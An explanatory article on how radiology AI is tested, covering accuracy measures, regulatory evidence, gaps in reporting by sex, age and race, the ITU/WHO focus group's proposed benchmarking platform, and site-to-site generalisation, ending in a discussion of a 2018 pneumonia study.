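# Testing radiology AI across countries, sexes and age groups: the case for one evaluation platform for all types of imaging

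## Radiology AI and how its accuracy is measured

Radiology is the branch of medicine that uses images of the inside of the body to diagnose and monitor disease. Radiology AI is software that analyses these images, almost always with a model trained on many earlier images with known diagnoses. Radiologists use it mainly as an aid, for example to move urgent scans to the front of the queue or to mark small nodules that a tired reader might miss.

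No other specialty has as much AI on the US market. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations up to June 2026 on the list of AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes, and 1,230 of them came under radiology. The yearly total for all specialties rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. (These are authorisations, not products: a new version of the same software can get its own line. And about a quarter of the entries are scanners and other imaging machines that include some AI.)

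Developers often test radiology AI on images from a handful of hospitals, so how well it works in another country, or in women over 80, may be unknown. A group working under two United Nations agencies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the World Health Organization, has proposed one shared testing platform to measure this. ITU's *Topic Description Document for the Topic Group on AI for radiology* (2023) describes the proposal. Most of the scores such a platform would report are calculated from a small table of the software's right and wrong calls.

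### Tasks and images

Classification software gives one answer for a whole image, such as whether a chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung. Detection software also marks where the abnormality is. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes a recent example that locates suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. Detection tools came first and remain the most widely validated and used, according to *AI Revolution in Radiology, Radiation Oncology and Nuclear Medicine*. Segmentation software outlines an organ or a tumour pixel by pixel, and measurement software returns a number, such as the volume of a nodule.

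The newest products draft the radiologist's report. *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026) describes one, still in development in June 2026, that would write preliminary reports covering more than 100 findings. The FDA had given it "breakthrough" status, which speeds the agency's review but does not permit sale. Harrison.ai announced in November that its own drafting software had received the same status (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).

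The images come from a few types of machine, or imaging modalities:

- X-ray (radiography): one flat picture from a brief burst of X-rays, the usual first look at lungs and bones.
- Mammography: low-dose X-ray of the breast, much used for screening healthy women.
- CT (computed tomography): X-rays from many angles, which a computer combines into slices through the body.
- MRI (magnetic resonance imaging): strong magnets and radio waves, good for soft tissue such as the brain.
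- Ultrasound: live pictures from the echoes of sound waves, through a handheld probe.
- PET (positron emission tomography): a map of where a radioactive tracer gathers, for instance in a tumour.

### From scores to right and wrong calls

Testing a classifier requires images that the developers did not train on and a reference standard for each image, which is the diagnosis that the tester treats as correct. Ideally, according to *Recommendations for the creation of benchmark datasets for reproducible artificial intelligence* (Sourlos, Vliegenthart and colleagues, 2024), that diagnosis comes from a biopsy or from follow-up long enough to settle the matter, such as two years for a lung nodule that turns out to be harmless. Often neither exists, since doctors don't biopsy patients who look healthy, so testers use the consensus or majority vote of several radiologists. The test then measures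 agreement with those radiologists, and it counts a correct AI answer as an error when they are wrong.

The AI gives every image a score, say from 0 to 1, and a decision threshold turns the scores into calls: at or above the threshold the AI calls the image positive, below it negative. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 chest X-rays, 100 of which show the finding, and the threshold is 0.5. The tester sets the calls against the reference standard and gets, for example, this:

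| | Finding present | Finding absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI calls positive | 85 (true positives, TP) | 90 (false positives, FP) | 175 |
| AI calls negative | 15 (false negatives, FN) | 810 (true negatives, TN) | 825 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

All the basic measures are ratios of these counts.

| Measure | In words | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all cases that have the finding | (TP + FN) / all | 100/1,000 = 10% |
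| Sensitivity | Share of cases with the finding that the AI calls positive | TP / (TP + FN) | 85/100 = 85% |
| Specificity | Share of cases without it that the AI calls negative | TN / (TN + FP) | 810/900 = 90% |
| False positive rate | Share of cases without it that the AI calls positive | FP / (FP + TN) = 1 − specificity | 90/900 = 10% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of positive calls that are right | TP / (TP + FP) | 85/175 = 49% |
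| Negative predictive value | Share of negative calls that are right | TN / (TN + FN) | 810/825 = 98% |
| Accuracy | Share of all calls that are right | (TP + TN) / all | 895/1,000 = 89.5% |

Accuracy in this narrow sense is a poor measure of performance when a finding is uncommon. A program that labeled all these X-rays negative would score 90%, half a percentage point higher than the AI, but would miss every patient with the finding.

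The PPV deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it is what a doctor wants to know on seeing a positive call, and it is not a property of the software alone. Sensitivity and specificity each use a single column of the table of calls, so the mix of sick and healthy patients drops out of the formula. The PPV uses the top row, which draws on both columns:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + \text{false positive rate} \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

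Take the same AI, with its sensitivity of 85% and false positive rate of 10%, to a screening programme where one person in 100 has the finding. Among 10,000 people it makes 85 correct positive calls and 990 wrong ones, a PPV of 8%. Run it instead on a test set that somebody has balanced, half with the finding and half without, and the PPV is 89%. For this reason Sourlos and colleagues advise testers who want to know how an AI will do in practice to keep the natural prevalence of the target population. (Sensitivity can shift between settings too, though for a clinical reason and not an arithmetical one: screening turns up earlier and fainter disease than an emergency department does.)

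### Moving the threshold

Nothing forces the threshold to be 0.5. Lower it and the AI catches more cases and raises more false alarms.

| Threshold | True positives (of 100) | False positives (of 900) | Sensitivity | False positive rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 | 18 | 60% | 2% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 85 | 90 | 85% | 10% | 49% |
| 0.2 | 95 | 270 | 95% | 30% | 26% |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots sensitivity (upwards) against false positive rate (to the right) for every possible threshold. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the AI calls nothing positive, to the top right, where it calls everything positive. The AUC is the area under this curve. Joining the three points above and the two corners with straight lines gives an AUC of 0.006 + 0.058 + 0.180 + 0.683, or about 0.93.

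That area has a concrete meaning. Pair each of the 100 X-rays that show the finding with each of the 900 that do not, which makes 90,000 pairs. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the X-ray with the finding has the higher score, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(S_{+} > S_{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(S_{+} = S_{-})$$

Here $S_{+}$ is the score of a randomly chosen case with the finding, and $S_{-}$ is the score of a randomly chosen case without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

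Researchers like the AUC because it does not require a choice of threshold and does not change with prevalence, but these properties are also weaknesses. The AUC is 0.93 for both the screening programme, where the PPV is 8%, and the balanced test set, where the PPV is 89%. A hospital also has to run the software at a particular threshold, and the AI can miss far more cases in one group of patients than in another at that threshold, even if the AUC is the same for both groups.

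Other tasks need other scores. For an outline, testers commonly use the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the AI's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas. If the AI outlines 100 pixels, the radiologist outlines 120, and they share 90, the score is 180/220, or 0.82. For a measurement, testers can use the average size of the error. For detection, they plot the share of lesions found against the number of false marks per image. A drafted report is harder to score because, if it covers 100 findings, checking it takes something like 100 separate tables of right and wrong calls, and many of those findings will be rare.

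### Internal tests, external tests, benchmarks and trials

The accuracy figures above all depend on where the 1,000 X-rays came from. An internal test uses images held back from the hospitals that supplied the training data, while an external test uses images from other hospitals. The difference matters because a model can learn the peculiarities of a site, such as its scanners and mix of patients, along with the disease. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of six studies that ran both tests, found that all six models did somewhat worse on outside data, often with the largest drop in specificity. Six studies is a small sample, and more research exists on how far scores fall from one country to another.

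In an external test, the hospital only has to be new to the model, so a hospital across town with the same scanners and similar patients qualifies. Researchers often use MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays, for external tests, but Sourlos and colleagues point out that most of it comes from the emergency department of a single hospital.

A single validation study reports how one or a few software products performed on the images the researchers had. A study of a rival product will use different images, a different reference standard and perhaps a different threshold, so a sensitivity of 90% in one and 85% in the other is weak evidence of which product is better. A benchmark removes those differences by testing every product on the same data and task and scoring them all in the same way. Sourlos and colleagues also require a benchmark dataset to contain expert-labelled cases that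 cover the whole spectrum of the disease and reflect the diversity of the target population and of the equipment. Few existing collections come close. In one review they cite, which covered studies that trained AI on public data to diagnose lung nodules, 49% of the studies used the same public CT collection or something derived from it.

It takes a clinical trial to show whether patients do better with radiology AI, because validation studies and benchmarks don't measure this. In a trial, doctors treat some patients with the AI's help and some without it, and researchers compare what happens to them. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) sorts studies into six levels of evidence: technical feasibility, the software's accuracy on its own, its effect on the radiologist's diagnosis, its effect on treatment, its effect on patients' health, and its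 cost to society. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC belong to the second level when the AI works alone.

Very few AI devices are known to have been tested prospectively, meaning on patients enrolled before their results were collected. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every AI device, in any specialty, that the FDA had authorised by December 2025, and found only 34 linked to a registered prospective trial. Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, reviewed the FDA's summaries for 717 radiology devices and found prospective testing for 33 and testing with a human operator for 56, though some summaries may omit tests that the makers ran. The usual US route to market, called 510(k), requires a maker to show that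 a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but does not require independent clinical data on performance or safety.

### How much testing there is

The most quoted figures on this subject come from *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases* (Liu et al., 2019), a review of studies published since 2012 that compared AI with clinicians on medical images. The search found 31,587 records. Of these, 69 studies gave enough data to fill in a table of right and wrong calls, 25 tested the model on external (out-of-sample) data, and 14 of those 25 also compared it with clinicians on the same cases. ITU cites these counts as a reason for standard benchmarks.

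ITU writes that a review of medical imaging AI analysed 31,587 studies, but that is the number of search results before screening. The review included 82 studies, of which only 25 had an external test. In the 14 studies that compared AI directly with clinicians, the AI had a pooled sensitivity of 87.0%, against 86.4% for the clinicians, and a specificity of 92.5%, against 90.5%. These figures are probably somewhat high, because the review used the most accurate result from each study.

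Antonissen and colleagues reviewed 173 radiology AI products with the CE mark, which a device needs for sale in the European Union. By March 2023, 66% had at least one peer-reviewed paper behind them, compared with 36% of 100 products in 2020. The other third had no published test, external or internal. Their makers had to give evidence to get the mark, but the public cannot see it. Of the 421 papers added in the 2023 update, 41% used data from more than one centre and only about 10% used data from more than one country.

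*The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest count of reporting by patient group. It covers 545 studies that tested 252 commercial products on external groups of patients. It leaves out products without such a study, so it cannot show what share of the market has gone untested. Even among the included products, 135 had only one study each, while Lunit Insight CXR, a chest X-ray product, had 34.

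Of the 545 studies, 392 gave the number of patients by sex, age or race, but only 77 (14% of the 545) also gave the AI's results for the same groups. Researchers recorded sex most often, in 366 of the 453 studies where patients could be of either sex (unlike studies of breast or prostate imaging, for example), but only 59 of the 366 also gave separate results for men and women. Forty studies gave both patient numbers and results by age, and eight gave both by race or ethnicity.

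| Imaging modality | Studies | Gave patient numbers by sex, age or race | Gave AI results by sex, age or race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 79 | 66 | 24 (30%) |
| Other X-ray | 63 | 53 | 19 (30%) |
| Mammography | 62 | 21 | 10 (16%) |
| CT | 215 | 170 | 21 (10%) |
| MRI | 90 | 62 | 7 (8%) |
| Ultrasound | 27 | 15 | 2 (7%) |
| PET | 5 | 3 | 0 |

(The last column adds up to 83 because it includes six studies that gave results for a group without saying how many patients were in it.)

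Walston and colleagues found no evidence that reporting results by group has become more common, although many guidelines now ask for it. The odds that a study did so rose by an estimated 4% per publication year, with a confidence interval running from a 4% fall to a 13% rise, and sponsorship by the manufacturer made no detectable difference. Their search ended in November 2024 and a single author did the work, so the exact counts may be slightly off. Regulators' documents do not fill the gap, at least in Japan. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* covered 20 approved products and found no performance figures by age, sex or ethnicity for any of them.

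How much could a missing breakdown matter? Walston and colleagues work out the worst case. If a group makes up a share $x$ of the patients, and the overall sensitivity is $S$, then the sensitivity within that group could be as low as

$$S_{\min} = 1 - \frac{1 - S}{x}$$

or zero, if the formula comes out negative. (Strictly, $x$ should be the group's share of the patients who have the finding, which is not always its share of everyone in the study.) In the example of the 1,000 X-rays, the AI missed 15 of 100 cases. Suppose 47 of the 100 were women, the average share of women in the Lunit studies. If all 15 missed cases were women, the sensitivity was 68% for women and 100% for men, and the published figure would still be 85%. This is a bound and not an observed gap, and nobody expects errors to fall that unevenly between the sexes. But the bound gets worse quickly as groups get smaller. Asian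 patients made up about 14% of the typical dataset that recorded race. With 14 such patients among the 100, the AI could miss every one of them, and the overall sensitivity could still be 85%.

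## The proposal made at the ITU/WHO focus group

A platform that scored each product separately for each group of patients would replace worst-case calculations like these with measurements. The plan for one came from the Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health, which ITU and WHO ran together. According to ITU's *Focus Group on "Artificial Intelligence for Health"*, an ITU standards committee set up the group at a meeting in Ljubljana in July 2018, and it closed on 30 September 2023. Its task was to develop a standard way of assessing AI that helps with diagnosis, triage or treatment. Anyone could join for free. Twenty-four topic groups each covered one area of health, and the members finished 36 documents.

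Darlington Akogo led the topic group on radiology. He works at minoHealth AI Labs, a company in Ghana that develops AI for chest X-rays and mammograms. He brought ITU's *Att.1* (2020) to an online meeting of the focus group on 7 and 8 May 2020, and this draft already contains the whole design. Akogo and his ten co-contributors started from the shortage of radiologists, citing about two in Liberia, 34 in Ghana and 200 in Kenya. AI might fill part of the gap, but there was no standard way to test it, and diverse test images were hard to collect. They proposed a "radiograph-agnostic" platform that would take any condition and any type of scan and show developers how well their AI does across locations, genders and ages.

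The draft mostly describes how the platform would benefit developers. A company that wants to test its AI abroad has to persuade one hospital after another to share private images, and the images it gets are often of poor quality or come from a narrow group of patients. With the platform, the company could test its AI at home first, then in neighbouring countries, then worldwide, to see how far it could safely expand.

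The focus group approved the final version on 15 September 2023, fifteen days before the group closed. The platform design in ITU's 2023 document is almost word for word the one from 2020. The main additions are chapters on ethics, types of imaging and file compression, a much longer list of metrics, and two trials. ITU classes the document as informative, so no developer, hospital or regulator has to follow it.

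### From uploaded images to a file of answers

Hospitals and imaging centres would supply the test images. Each would register, pass a check and upload its images with a spreadsheet giving each patient's age and gender and the facility's location. A patient from Accra scanned in London would therefore be recorded under the UK. In return for the images, the platform would credit the facility by name, which the group hoped would be enough incentive.

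The group planned to start with 12 chest conditions and three public collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and one from the US National Institutes of Health. By the group's count, these hold 696,236 images. All three come from American hospitals, so the first version would have had a location score for only one country, and its "global" score would have used only American data. A developer in Ghana would have found no data for its country, region or continent.

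A separate panel of expert radiologists for each condition would then review the submitted images, reject poor ones, and make sure that the test set included edge cases and a diverse mix of patients. The stated goal is a "proportional amount" of each demographic group and its intersections. It is unclear whether this means in proportion to the population or in equal numbers, which would produce very different test sets. The group also doesn't explain where its "true labels" would come from, and the chapter on test labels in ITU's 2023 document is a three-line outline. The panel might set the reference standard, or the hospital's own diagnosis might be used.

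Deliberately including many edge cases also makes the AI's accuracy lower than a hospital would see in an ordinary week. That is fine for a stress test, but if the panel found more hard cases among old patients than young ones, the AI would look worse for the old partly because of how the panel chose the cases.

The developer would then register, perhaps with a visit from the local WHO or ITU office and for a moderate fee, and download the test images without any information about the patients. The download would include a CSV file (a plain-text spreadsheet) with a column of image IDs and an empty column headed "class". The developer would run its AI on its own computers, fill in the empty column and send the file back. The group chose this method so that no company would have to hand over its software, but it would not stop a developer from asking a radiologist to fill in the answers.

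One column is too few for the scores that the platform is supposed to report. An ROC curve needs the AI's graded scores, while accuracy needs yes-or-no calls and therefore a decision threshold. If developers enter graded scores, the platform has to choose the threshold for them, and the design has no rule for that. If they enter calls, the ROC curve shrinks to a single point joined to the two corners, and the area under it is just an average:

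$$\text{AUC}_{\text{one point}} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity}}{2}$$

For the AI in the 1,000 X-ray example, with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%, this gives 0.875, compared with about 0.93 from the three thresholds, even though the AI and the images are the same. Asking for graded scores and the developer's own threshold is a small change that would solve the problem.

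### Precision evaluation

The group calls its way of reporting results precision evaluation. The platform would report the ROC curve, the AUC and the accuracy under three headings, and break the AUC down further within each.

| Heading | Sub-categories | Further AUCs inside each sub-category |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The developer's country, region (such as West Africa) and continent; global | One for each gender and one for each age group |
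| Gender | Male, female | One for each age group |
| Age | Whichever age groups the data contain | One for each gender |

With five age groups, and with the gender and age headings covering the worldwide data, each condition gets 42 different AUCs, eight at each of the four levels of location and ten for the pairs of gender and age. The 12 chest conditions would need 504. The scheme combines only two attributes at a time. Read literally, it would give a score for women in Ghana and a score for women over 80, but none for women over 80 in Ghana. The group would let the platform drop levels when data are scarce, so a condition with few images might get only a continental and a global score. There would be no gender heading for conditions that affect only one gender, such as prostate cancer.

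A less obvious limit of the location scores is that they are centred on the country where the developer built the AI. A hospital in Vietnam considering Ghanaian software would find national, West African, African and global scores, and only the global score would cover its own patients. Two products from different countries would also get their country scores on different images, so a buyer could compare them only on the global score. The home-country score may not be an external test either, if the local hospitals that supplied the test images also supplied the training images. These problems would be easy to fix because every image is labelled with its country, so the platform could report a score for each country that has enough images.

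The proposed platform covers sex and age but not race, which is odd because ITU's 2023 document also describes experiments on race and medical imaging. Judy Wawira Gichoya of Emory University School of Medicine, one of the document's contributors, and her colleagues trained models to recognise patients' self-reported race from the image alone. On chest X-rays from outside the training hospitals, the models reached an average AUC of 0.949. Human experts cannot recognise race from these images, so a radiologist overseeing the AI would have little chance of noticing that it made more mistakes for one race. Gichoya and her colleagues recommend auditing AI by racial identity, sex and age. Racial categories differ from one country to the next, which is a respectable reason to leave race off a worldwide form, but Akogo's group does not give this reason or any other.

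### Local radiologists as the yardstick

The mock-up of the platform shows the score of human radiologists next to each of the AI's scores. These "test radiologists" would be volunteers from as many countries as possible. They would read the test images without seeing the correct answers, and ideally each would read images from their own region. The platform would then compare the AI's score in West Africa with that of West African radiologists.

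This means that the yardstick changes from place to place. Here is what that does to three regions, with invented numbers:

| | Region A | Region B | Region C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of the AI | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| AUC of local radiologists | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Difference | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.06 |

The AI performs equally well in regions A and B, but it does better than the radiologists in one and worse in the other. Region C is more worrying because the AI performs worst there, yet looks best when compared with the radiologists.

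A low score for the radiologists in C could have two causes. Their images might be harder to read, because of older machines or more advanced disease, or the radiologists might be less practised at this task. Write $H_{ij}$ for the score of region $i$'s radiologists on region $j$'s images. The difference between the radiologists of regions 1 and 2, each on their own images, then splits into two parts:

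$$H_{11} - H_{22} = (H_{11} - H_{12}) + (H_{12} - H_{22})$$

The first bracket measures the effect of changing the images while the readers stay the same, and the second measures the effect of changing the readers on the same images. Both contain $H_{12}$, the score of region 1's radiologists on region 2's images. The platform would never collect this score, because radiologists would read only images from their own region. Having all the radiologists read a common set of images would supply it.

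Even so, I think the local comparison is useful, because a hospital in West Africa needs to know how the AI compares with its own staff, not with the best radiologists in the world. If its images are hard to read, they are hard for both, and a comparison on the same images accounts for that, while an AUC of 0.78 alone does not. It therefore makes sense to report both the AUC and the local comparison, as the mock-up does.

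Akogo's group suggests that comparing an AI with radiologists could help to decide how much autonomy it should have. Using the difference this way would be a problem in region C, because it would give the most autonomy to the AI that makes the most mistakes, in the place with the weakest human check on it.

The radiologist benchmark would also be least local where it matters most, because a country with too few test radiologists would be given the regional, continental or global average instead. Liberia, which has two radiologists, would almost certainly get one of these broader averages. For many patients there, the alternative to the AI may be that no radiologist looks at the scan. The test radiologists would also be at a disadvantage, because the privacy rules would hide the patient's age and gender, which a radiologist in a clinic normally knows.

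### The argument in six premises

The argument from Akogo's group can be broken into six premises, though the group did not present it step by step. The group supports some of these premises better than others.

1. Accuracy in one place does not predict accuracy in another. The group relies on one study, by Zech and colleagues, of an AI that detected pneumonia less well at hospitals outside its training data.
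2. An average hides differences between groups of patients, and scores for each group reveal them. The support here is Gichoya's work on race, which shows that a model could treat groups differently and does not measure how accurate any product is for men and women or for young and old.
3. It is possible to sample the groups and the edge cases well enough to measure them. The group offers no calculation. The size of the test set is a bullet point in an outline.
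4. One platform can serve every imaging modality. The 2023 document describes eleven kinds of imaging and image-guided treatment, but every test on the platform would be image classification, and both trials used chest X-rays.
5. A shared, independent test gives results that others can trust. The group points to how few published studies had an external test.
6. It is possible to gather diverse data. The group mentions minoHealth's work with institutions in Ghana to collect mammograms and chest X-rays, and hopes that other members will bring in more.

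If all six are true, somebody should build the platform. If some are false, parts of the proposal would still be useful. If one platform cannot handle every modality, separate platforms for mammography and chest X-ray could still report scores by age. If there are too few data on women over 80, separate scores for men and women would still be worth having. A failure to gather diverse data would do much more damage, because the platform could not sample different populations and its "global" score would still be based on American data.

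The first premise also creates a problem for the platform. If accuracy at one hospital is a poor guide to accuracy at the next, then a score for Ghana based on a handful of Ghanaian hospitals may be a poor guide to accuracy at the others. The proposal works only if accuracy varies enough between places to make testing in each worthwhile, but is similar enough within a place that a few hospitals can represent the rest. Whether this is true is an empirical question, and the answer may differ for countries, regions and continents.

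Six of the eleven people behind the 2020 draft worked for minoHealth or Braid.Health, a US company, and every product in the draft's list of existing AI belongs to one of the two. These six were helping to design a test for their own companies' software. That is common when industry helps to write standards, and people who build these systems know where they fail. But the conflict-of-interest section in ITU's 2020 draft is blank, and the one in the 2023 document records that no contributor made a declaration.

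### What the group built and tested

The platform got as far as a prototype. Screenshots show four panels, for Ghana, West Africa, Africa and the world, each with an ROC curve and the accuracy of the AI and the radiologists. The numbers are placeholders, with the AI scoring 80% and the radiologists 75% in every panel.

The group also ran a trial audit of COVID-Next, an open-source model that classifies chest X-rays. It used different software for this, an auditing website from the focus group's Open Code Initiative, a volunteer project to write open-source tools for assessing health AI. Vasantha Kumar Venugopal supplied unpublished test data from Mahajan Imaging in India. The data covered 917 chest X-ray cases, 436 with COVID-19 and 481 without. The reference standard for the positive cases was a laboratory test (RT-PCR), not a radiologist's reading.

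This was a proper external test, in a country far from where most public data come from, and its result would have been a useful check on the first premise. COVID-Next had an accuracy of 94.76% on its usual test images, according to the compression experiments in the same document, but the group did not report its accuracy on the Indian X-rays. The published report is a form from 2022 with most fields empty. It lists accuracy and the F1 score (which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value) as the model's metrics but gives no values for either. It also has no breakdown by gender or age.

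A draft checklist for developers, adapted from a questionnaire of the focus group, accompanied the audit. It covers a product from the origin of its training data to the plan for checking it after release, and most questions are mandatory. Some of these are more demanding than the platform. For instance, developers would have to state their decision threshold and its clinical significance, and whether they had estimated how far performance varies with age, sex, race and other illnesses. They would also have to say whether anyone had compared the outcomes of patients with and without the AI. Auditors would check the developers' answers against records and test cases.

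The other trial, in which minoHealth tested its own software, has results. The company randomly selected 100 chest X-rays from three collections: 59 from Euracare, a diagnostic centre in Accra, 20 from a Vietnamese dataset and 21 from CheXpert in the US. It ran two AI systems on them to detect cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). Four radiologists with 5 to 20 years of experience read the same images independently.

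| Condition | AUC of the two AI systems | AUC of the four radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 0.90 and 0.97 | 0.77 to 0.87 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.97 and 0.91 | 0.75 to 0.86 |

Both systems beat every radiologist on both conditions. The large gap is encouraging, but 100 images is a small test, and the summary pools the three countries, so it is unclear whether the AI did as well in Vietnam as in Ghana. Separate scores would not have helped much, because with 20 images, half of them showing the condition, the AUC is calculated from only 100 pairs of sick and healthy patients. If the AI ranks a single sick patient below all ten healthy ones, the AUC falls by 0.10.

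The comparison with the radiologists may also be uneven, because Akogo, who contributed the account, does not say whether they gave yes-or-no answers or graded their confidence. If they answered yes or no, each radiologist's AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, while the AI's is the area under a full curve. In the example of the 1,000 X-rays, that difference alone changed the AUC by about 0.05. This is half the gap between the best AI and the best radiologist here, so it would not explain the whole result.

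The group's design called for a comparison with local radiologists, but the radiologists worked in Ghana, so the Vietnamese and American images had no such comparison. minoHealth concludes that its systems can match several radiologists working together, although the summary reports only the radiologists' individual results. The company also tested the systems on a larger Ghanaian set of 561 X-rays, but the summary omits the scores.

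Neither trial used the group's proposed platform or reported an AUC by location, gender or age. The "Results" chapter of ITU's 2023 document contains only a template instruction to insert the reports of the benchmarking runs.

### After the focus group

In July 2023, ITU, WHO and the World Intellectual Property Organization launched the Global Initiative on AI for Health, which took over the focus group's work. ITU's *Shaping ethics, regulation and standardization in AI for health*, the focus group's final report, describes the Open Code Initiative's software as a proof of concept and the work as a whole as "far from complete". The focus group did not cover large language models, because they became popular only when it was about to close.

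The focus group's successor has moved away from testing products. In *Global Initiative on AI for Health (GI-AI4H)*, Muralidharan, Ng and colleagues (2025), several of them WHO staff, describe its purpose as harmonising governance. At the initiative's second meeting, in Singapore in March 2025, the working group on evaluation said that its role was to give governments toolkits and that it was not in a position to certify or evaluate specific tools (ITU, 2025). Its members wanted to consider a model's cost, safety and effect in real clinics as well as its accuracy. That is a reasonable priority for a health ministry, but it leaves nobody to run the exam Akogo had in mind.

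Six topic groups presented their work in Singapore, on maternal and child health, falls, traditional medicine, malaria, point-of-care diagnosis and oral health. No radiology group presented. The closest plan to the 2020 idea came from the malaria group, led by Rose Nakasi of Makerere University in Uganda. The group planned to standardise the testing of AI that finds malaria in microscope images. It intended to use Codabench, an existing benchmarking website, so it would not have to build its own platform.

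The working group on data had more general plans for a common format for describing health datasets, an index for finding them, and later a trial of federated evaluation, in which the model is sent to the hospital and the patient data stay there. It was already using the Open Code software to host benchmarking tools. The work relied on volunteers and in-kind contributions, and the group's presenters warned that expanding it would take more money.

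Part of this has since become a project. WebWire's *Advancing AI for health* (2026), a WHO press release from December, reports that the third meeting drew more than 700 people to Hangzhou in September 2026. Health officials from ten countries, including Ghana, named locally validated AI as a shared priority. One of the initiative's four areas of work for 2026–2027 is a "benchmarking challenge" to explore how to test models on real patient data without moving sensitive information out of the institutions holding it. This reverses the 2020 design, which sent the images to the developer and kept the model there. The release does not specify which diseases or types of imaging the challenge will cover, and none of the four areas is a platform for radiology.

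## Whether accuracy carries over from one country to another

The proposal's first premise is that accuracy in one place does not predict accuracy in another. Its only support for this is a 2018 study of pneumonia on chest X-rays that included only American hospitals. Newer tests, spanning up to 26 countries, confirm that accuracy varies from site to site, sometimes by a lot, but there is little evidence that differences between countries explain this variation.

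### What changes at a new hospital

An AI can score differently at a new hospital for several unrelated reasons.

| What differs | Example | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners and protocols | Another manufacturer's machine, or bedside X-rays instead of standing ones | Sensitivity, specificity and AUC can all fall, because the images look unlike the training images |
| Disease mix and severity | Large collapsed lungs in one hospital, small ones in another | Sensitivity changes, and so does specificity if the patients without the finding have other illnesses |
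| Prevalence | 10% of patients have the finding in one place, 1% in another | Predictive values change, even if sensitivity, specificity and AUC stay the same |
| Labelling habits | One hospital counts "possible pneumonia" as pneumonia, another does not | Measured accuracy changes, even if the AI gives the same answers |
| Cues to the hospital | A marker or text in the corner of the image | High scores at the training hospitals that disappear elsewhere |

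Each of these problems has a different remedy. A hospital can correct for prevalence with simple arithmetic. Unfamiliar scanners require more varied training images or adjustment at the new site. If the labels differ, the AI may be fine, and retraining would be wasted effort. Cues to the hospital are the worst case, because the model's good scores came partly from recognising where the images were taken. The proposed platform would report an AUC for each country, but a low AUC would not show a developer which of these problems to fix.

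A difference in prevalence alone can greatly change an AI's positive predictive value. Among 10,000 people, an AI with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity makes 900 correct positive calls and 900 wrong ones if 10% have the finding, a predictive value of 50%. If only 1% have it, the AI makes 90 correct positive calls and 990 wrong ones, and the predictive value falls to about 8%.

Sultan, Beaumel and colleagues (2026), in *International Multicenter Validation of an Expanded AI Diagnostic System for 18 Pathologies*, found much the same with a real product, the Rayvolve X-ray software from the French company AZmed. Its sensitivity for tuberculosis was 95.2% and its specificity was 87.2%. Only 1.2% of the cases had the disease, so 8.3% of the positive results were correct (the positive predictive value). In a clinic where 10% of patients had tuberculosis, that value would be about 45%. To calculate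 it for its own patients, a hospital needs the sensitivity and specificity at the threshold the product uses. The platform's main figures, AUC and accuracy, would not be enough.

### The 2018 pneumonia study

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained the same type of neural network on images from NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both, and tested each version on images it had not seen. These are the AUCs:

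| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on Indiana | Tested on NIH and Mount Sinai mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

ITU reports the study's AUC as 0.93–0.94 on data from the training sites and 0.75–0.89 on external data. These are the confidence intervals around two single results, the 0.931 and 0.815 in the bottom row, although they look like ranges across several hospitals.

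Comparing those two results is also misleading. The model trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.733 on NIH images and 0.805 on Mount Sinai images, so it did no worse in Indiana than at either hospital that supplied its training images. It reached 0.931 only when the two test sets were combined, because pneumonia labels were much more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of X-rays) than at NIH (1.2%). About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the combined test set therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH.

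The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia is ranked above a randomly chosen one without it, with ties counting half. In about 73% of such pairs, the pneumonia case is from Mount Sinai and the other X-ray is from NIH. A program that scored images only by hospital would rank all of those pairs correctly and tie on another 25%, giving an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this and got 0.861.

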